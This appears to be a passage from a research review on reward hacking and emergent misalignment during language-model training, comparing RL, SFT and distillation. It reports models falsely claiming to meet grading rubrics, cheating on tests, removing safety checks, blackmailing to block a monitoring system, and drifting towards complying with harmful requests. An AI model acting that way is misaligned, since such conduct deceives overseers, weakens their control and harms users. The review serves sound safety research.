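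After 600 RL steps, a search for suspicious phrases flagged 75.2% of the answers from the SFT group and 1.7% of those from the distillation group. The flagged answers often claimed to meet the rubric when they didn't. One got a perfect score after claiming to be at least 7,000 words long and to include the full derivation, which it didn't include. When the researchers told the judge to ignore such claims, the SFT group's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the distillation group's fell only from 0.894 to 0.889.

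The SFT teacher's answers are the likely cause. The teacher was told to maximize its score on the rubric, so its answers may have included claims of success that the students copied and RL then amplified. That instruction can't be the only cause, because the SFT group hacked the reward in a different way in a separate run without it. By step 896 of that run, 42.6% of the group's answers looked like outlines of what an answer should discuss, and the judge often gave them credit.

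Distillation and SFT still differ in more than the source of the answers. Distillation also gives a richer signal, and the two stages used different batch sizes and learning rates. The gap was also much smaller in the main results, where an independent judge that discounted unsupported claims gave the 7B models 0.815 after SFT and RL and 0.829 after distillation and RL. Isolating the effect of the answers' source would require distilling the teacher's probabilities on the teacher's own answers, as Piskorz and colleagues did in their study of forgetting.

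SFT before RL doesn't always encourage hacking. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026), RL on command-line agents improved scores on the training tasks but lowered them elsewhere, which the researchers interpret as reward hacking. With the same rewards, starting from SFT on more diverse data prevented the decline. Their explanation is that a model that can already solve the tasks has less need for shortcuts.

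### The order and number of samples

The sampling schedule can determine when hacking takes over, even when the starting model, problems and loophole are the same. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 RL runs on programming problems with Qwen3 models of 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half the sampled answers were hacks.

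A higher hack rate before training didn't necessarily lead to an earlier onset of hacking. Drawing more samples per prompt did make the onset earlier, plausibly because a rare hack is then more likely to appear and be reinforced. Ordering problems from easy to hard also made hacking worse. Deng and colleagues fitted a simulator to a few runs and used it to search for better orderings of the same problems. The orderings they found delayed the onset by 96.6%, so the models trained for nearly twice as long before hacks became dominant.

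Whether a learned reward is faulty can depend on the samples it scores. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025), a reward model learns to distinguish a student model's answers from a teacher's, and the student is trained to produce answers that the reward model classifies as the teacher's. When the researchers froze the reward model after training it on an early version of the student, the student began to exploit it after about 300 steps, producing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that looked little like the teacher's. By then, the student's answers were unlike those the reward model had been trained to score. When the researchers instead kept updating the reward model on the student's latest answers, training stayed stable for thousands of steps.

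## Broad misalignment from narrow training

A model that learns to cheat on programming tests may also start to behave badly in settings unrelated to code. Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow harmful task. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained insecure code and did not warn the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice.

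Subliminal learning, the transfer of a trait through unrelated text, came up as a possible factor in the perfect-labels experiment. In the standard example, which *Beyond Owls* (2026) credits to Cloud and colleagues, a teacher model prompted to prefer owls writes sequences of numbers, and a student model fine-tuned on those numbers comes to prefer owls too.

In both discoveries, the student trained on text it hadn't written. If the misalignment comes from that text, a model that trains on its own answers should be safer. RL and on-policy distillation can test this.

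### A reward for wrong answers

In the OpenAI paper *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used RL to train the reasoning model o3-mini on health, legal and car-maintenance questions and on coding tasks. The grader rewarded accurate answers in one arm and inaccurate answers in the other. The models wrote their own answers in both arms, so the grader was the only planned difference.

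The models rewarded for wrong answers became increasingly misaligned on 44 unrelated prompts, such as a question about what they would do as ruler of the world. The misalignment did not require text from any other model. Later checkpoints also became incoherent, so the researchers reported results from the last one with less than 5% incoherent answers.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a reward, though only a single number, can produce such a broad change because the model already has a representation of misaligned behaviour, which the reward only has to select. Rewarding bad advice about cars would then select a character that also behaves badly elsewhere. In GPT-4o, they found an internal feature for a "toxic persona" that was more active in models fine-tuned on bad advice. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned.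 Such characters sometimes appeared by name in the reasoning of the o3-mini models trained with RL, including "AntiGPT" and a "bad boy" persona.

The researchers repeated the RL experiment on a "helpful-only" version of o3-mini, which had no safety training. It became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained version. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o on written bad advice, safety training made no meaningful difference. They hypothesize that the starting model's behaviour matters more when training is on-policy.

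Reweighting shows why this is plausible. Suppose a safety-trained model answers in a malicious character 1% of the time and a helpful-only model does so 5% of the time. In both models, 90% of the answers in that character are wrong, compared with 10% of the other answers. If training keeps only the wrong answers, the character's share rises to 8% in the safety-trained model and 32% in the helpful-only one. SFT on a fixed set of answers would instead push both models towards the dataset's share.

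The evidence for the hypothesis is indirect because the SFT runs used GPT-4o and the RL runs used o3-mini. Fine-tuning both versions of o3-mini on the same wrong answers would be a better test.

### When the narrow task is reward hacking

Developers rarely reward wrong answers on purpose, but they can do so by accident if the reward is faulty. Wang and colleagues tested a model from the o3-mini family that had learned during RL to cheat on about 80% of its programming tasks. A second copy, trained on the same tasks with a stricter grader, almost never cheated.

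Both copies scored 0% on the main misalignment test. But the cheating copy more often confidently answered questions that required tools it didn't have, and more often removed safety checks that blocked another goal. GPT-4o showed the same two changes after SFT on 6,000 synthetic examples of cheating, so the spread to these behaviors did not depend on who wrote the cheating answers.

The score of 0% may understate misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. Even with 90% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the usual test questions were misaligned. When they added a system prompt with instructions to format each answer as a Python string, the rate was 25.0%. A model can therefore pass ordinary tests and still give misaligned answers when a prompt resembles its training data.

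Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found broader effects from hacking. They used GRPO to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and included hints about ways to cheat in the prompt. Their misalignment score combined eight ratings from an automated auditor with results from two scenarios. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop the installation of a monitoring system, and in the other it could frame a colleague. Misalignment rose as the models learned to hack, but not in runs where the model never learned to hack. Models trained on a version without the loopholes also had lower misalignment scores than the hackers. All these runs used on-policy training, so it can't explain the rise in misalignment by itself.

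Inoculation prompting largely prevented the misalignment from spreading. The prompt included a sentence telling the model that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. The model still learned to hack, but its misalignment score stayed close to the scores of models that hadn't learned to. This result may not hold everywhere, since a replication by Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from such prompts in the models they tested.

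Jose and Stastny then asked whether the model could learn the same idea before RL. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a way for developers to find and fix flaws. Afterwards the model spoke favourably of hacking, even when challenged, and approved more of its own hacks. Yet the same RL made it more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other model. The documents had already raised the score before RL, mainly in the blackmail scenario, but the final gap remained when the researchers left that scenario out.

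Training a model on documents can influence what it learns from later RL. Another set of documents linked reward hacking to consequentialist ethics, which judges acts by their outcomes, and models trained on it became more consequentialist when they learned to hack. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one, such as the link between hacking and being a bad actor. They tested only one model and one RL environment, and a larger or more specific set might work better.

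Removing the hacks from the data may not prevent misalignment either. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu et al., 2026) cites a result from Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), where filtering out reward-hacking episodes did not remove the misalignment that followed. The 2026 paper treats this as subliminal learning.

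### Three ways to learn from a misaligned teacher

Askin and colleagues made misaligned teachers by fine-tuning aligned models on one narrow kind of harmful answer, such as bad medical advice. Each student started from the same aligned model as its teacher and trained on harmless prompts. In SFT and off-policy distillation, the teacher wrote the answers, and a judge model removed any that looked misaligned or incoherent.

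The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B students gave misaligned answers after training, averaged over four teachers. The teachers gave misaligned answers 83.3% of the time, and the original model did so 6.7% of the time.

| Training | Who writes the answers | What the student learns from at each token | After varied chat prompts | After maths prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Teacher | The token the teacher wrote | 57.6% | 25.6% |
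| On-policy distillation | Student | The teacher's probability for the student's token | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Off-policy distillation | Teacher | The teacher's probabilities for every possible token | 71.5% | 31.8% |

On the chat prompts, students that wrote all their own answers became more misaligned than students trained on the teacher's answers. But with all twelve teachers and a wider set of test questions, the two kinds of distillation led to nearly the same amount of misalignment. On-policy and off-policy students averaged 41.2% and 39.9% in Llama, 38.9% and 39.7% in Qwen3-14B, and 36.5% and 36.0% in OLMo 3 7B. SFT led to less misalignment in all three models, between 26% and 30%.

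SFT and off-policy distillation use the same text, so the 14-point gap between them on the chat prompts suggests that distillation's richer signal caused it. On-policy and off-policy distillation differ in which model writes the text, how many tokens the teacher scores at each position, and the direction of the KL divergence. Piskorz and colleagues found that the direction can change what a student learns, so the near tie between the two kinds of distillation might result from effects that cancel out.

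Askin and colleagues found that filtering out the on-policy students' misaligned answers during training made almost no difference to how misaligned the students became. They were testing whether the students occasionally wrote something harmful and the teacher's high scores then made such answers common. Before each update, a judge checked the student's answers and discarded the misaligned or incoherent ones, which removed 15–20% of the samples. Misalignment was 39.6% with the filter and 39.3% without it in Llama, 37.6% and 36.8% in Qwen, and 33.8% and 34.4% in OLMo.

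### How harmless text can carry a trait

Cloud and colleagues explained subliminal learning through gradients, for a teacher and student that start from the same weights. Suppose the student has these original weights, and the teacher's weights differ from them by a small change δ. The student's first distillation step is then approximately ηFδ, where η is the learning rate and F is a matrix that measures how the next-token probabilities respond to changes in the weights. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

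δ · (ηFδ) = η · E[ (δ · ∇ log π(token))² ] ≥ 0

The average runs over positions in the training text and possible next tokens. An average of squares can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the text is about and whoever wrote it. If δ came from one small gradient step towards harmful answers, the student's step also makes those answers more likely or leaves their probability unchanged.

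The formula is the same for both directions of KL because they agree when two models are very close. SFT on the teacher's unfiltered text has the same average first step but more noise, which may be one reason it passed on less misalignment.

The text affects the result only through F. On a routine maths solution, a misaligned teacher and an aligned student may predict almost the same tokens, so the overlap is small. Real teachers differ from their students by more than a small step, so the formula is only a rough guide to a full training run. But it fits the maths results, where the students saw more than six times as many answers per epoch and took twice as many steps overall, yet picked up much less misalignment.

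### Swapping the teacher and the data source

In SFT, one teacher supplies both the text and the signal. Distillation can separate them, because a teacher can score text that another model wrote. Askin and colleagues took two Qwen3-14B models, one misaligned on medical tutoring and the other on sports summaries. They ran off-policy distillation with every combination of teacher and author, using the same harmless prompts each time. The last four columns show how often the student gave misaligned answers on four kinds of task.

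| Teacher misaligned on | Author misaligned on | Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | Medical advice | Finance tutoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring | Medical tutoring | 65.2% | 25.8% | 74.8% | 45.2% |
| Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | 61.5% | 26.5% | 76.0% | 42.8% |
| Sports summaries | Medical tutoring | 5.0% | 19.5% | 20.8% | 5.8% |
| Sports summaries | Sports summaries | 8.5% | 24.5% | 22.2% | 10.5% |

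Changing the author moved each rate by at most 5 points, while changing the teacher moved the rate for medical tutoring by more than 50 points. The student's pattern of misalignment follows the teacher. Other pairs of tasks, including two with Llama models, gave similar results.

Askin and colleagues conclude that the teacher determines the pattern of misalignment, while the data affects how much of it there is. The evidence for the data's effect comes mainly from the maths experiments, since changing who wrote the data made little difference in the swap. In one maths experiment, Llama students trained on 2,000 problems using a misaligned teacher's token probabilities as the signal. They reached 28.0% misalignment when the teacher had written the solutions and 21.8% when the solutions were the dataset's own reference answers. Students therefore became somewhat misaligned even when they trained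 on correct solutions, because the signal came from a misaligned teacher.

The researchers also did the reverse, distilling an aligned teacher into students that SFT on harmful answers had made misaligned. They used 800 of those same answers for the distillation. Misalignment fell from 75.3% to 3.3% in Llama and from 70.1% to 0.4% in Qwen, so the same text could increase or reduce misalignment depending on the training signal.

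The most direct test of whether it matters who writes the training text kept the teacher, the off-policy loss and the direction of KL fixed. The misaligned teacher wrote the answers in one arm, and the aligned starting model wrote them once, before training, in the other. Students in both arms became misaligned at similar rates. With teachers misaligned on summarization, for example, the rates were 18.6% and 19.8% in Llama and 20.5% and 20.6% in Qwen. Using the starting model's text did not reduce misalignment in this test, but that arm did not draw fresh samples from the student during training.

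In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), on-policy distillation also transferred a harmless trait, a preference for lions, between models with only 160 million parameters. On-policy distillation can also help preserve good traits. Shang and colleagues found that refusals distilled from a safety-pretrained teacher lasted longer when the student wrote the answers.

### A judge that only gives scores

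In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) tested whether one score per answer could also pass on a hidden trait, as a distillation teacher's scores for every token can. They used GRPO to train students with 1 to 2 billion parameters to write lists of invented words or numbers. The reward was the list's log-probability under a judge, which was a copy of the student's original model prompted or fine-tuned to favor a particular animal.

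Each run had a counterpart with the same starting weights and prompts but a judge that preferred a different animal. Of 46 valid set-ups, 17 showed a statistically reliable shift, always towards the judge's animal. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative odds of the two animals' names by about 7% between the paired runs.

In two set-ups, Kim and Choi scored every answer with both judges and used the average as the reward in both runs, which removed only the difference between the judges. The students changed as much overall as before, but the animal preference no longer transferred. Few experiments isolate the content of a reward this well, and the result shows that a reward can pass on a trait through text that only the student wrote.

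The mechanism is the same covariance described in the sections on refusals and sycophancy, but here it acts across prompts. A list contributes to the transfer if the judge scores it unusually high and making the list more likely also makes the animal's name more likely. The second condition depends on the student's weights, which may be why scores from judges built from a different model family still reflected the judges' preference but produced no reliable transfer.

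Kim and Choi also used judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers. When choosing how to describe themselves, some Qwen students shifted towards the judge's preference by at most about one percentage point. Transfer was reliable at the end of training in six of the twelve set-ups, and in two of those it went against the judge's preference. A judge that gives marks out of ten would produce many ties and might pass on less than one that scores by log-probability.

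### Drift without a misaligned teacher

Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, found that self-distillation can undo refusals even when the teacher starts out safe. They trained 14B models on 20 harmful requests that the models initially refused or answered safely. The teacher was the current model with a harmless cue added to its prompt, such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls". After each update, the updated model became the teacher.

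When the cue was "Excellent" and the teacher wrote the answers, compliance with a separate set of harmful requests rose from 31% to 97% in Qwen3 and from 26% to 94% in Phi-4. When the student wrote the answers (on-policy), compliance reached between 47% and 57%. With the owl cue, it reached 73% in Qwen3 even on-policy. Using a request not to help as the cue did not cause the same rise.

A fixed teacher gives the student a target where training can stop, but here the target moves with the student, so a small shift caused by the cue can build up. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that most of the change was in the first few tokens of an answer, where models usually decide whether to refuse. On-policy sampling reduced the damage in most comparisons, but the direction of the KL divergence changed too. The researchers selected the training epoch with the highest harmful scores, so the figures describe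 roughly the worst point of each run.

### Where a model's own answers helped

Dubiński and colleagues found partial protection in a set-up without a teacher's scores. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B each wrote obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, as a system prompt instructed. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on its own answers or the other model's, with the same prompt in place. They kept only answers in which no word started with "a". Without a filter of some kind, a model would learn almost nothing from its own samples, because of the zero-gradient identity.

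With the training prompt, 11.6% of GPT-4.1's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned after training on its own text, compared with 21.6% after training on Qwen's. Under two similar prompts that didn't ask for wrong answers, the model trained on its own text showed no misalignment. In a second pair of models, DeepSeek-V3.1 also benefited substantially from training on its own text, but Qwen3-32B did not. This training may help partly because a model's own answers, sampled under the training prompt, change it less.

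Wang and colleagues saw a related effect when they trained GPT-4o on text written by people. Within 5 to 10 steps of SFT, the model began to give incoherent and mildly misaligned answers, though some of the data was harmless. Both problems decreased when GPT-4o first made small edits to the training answers. The researchers doubt that this is emergent misalignment, because the toxic persona feature was hardly active.

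In these two cases, the misalignment came from the training text, so training on text closer to the model's own could reduce it. A misaligned teacher or a reward for wrong answers pushes the model in the same direction on every new sample, and in those cases training on the model's own answers did not prevent misalignment.
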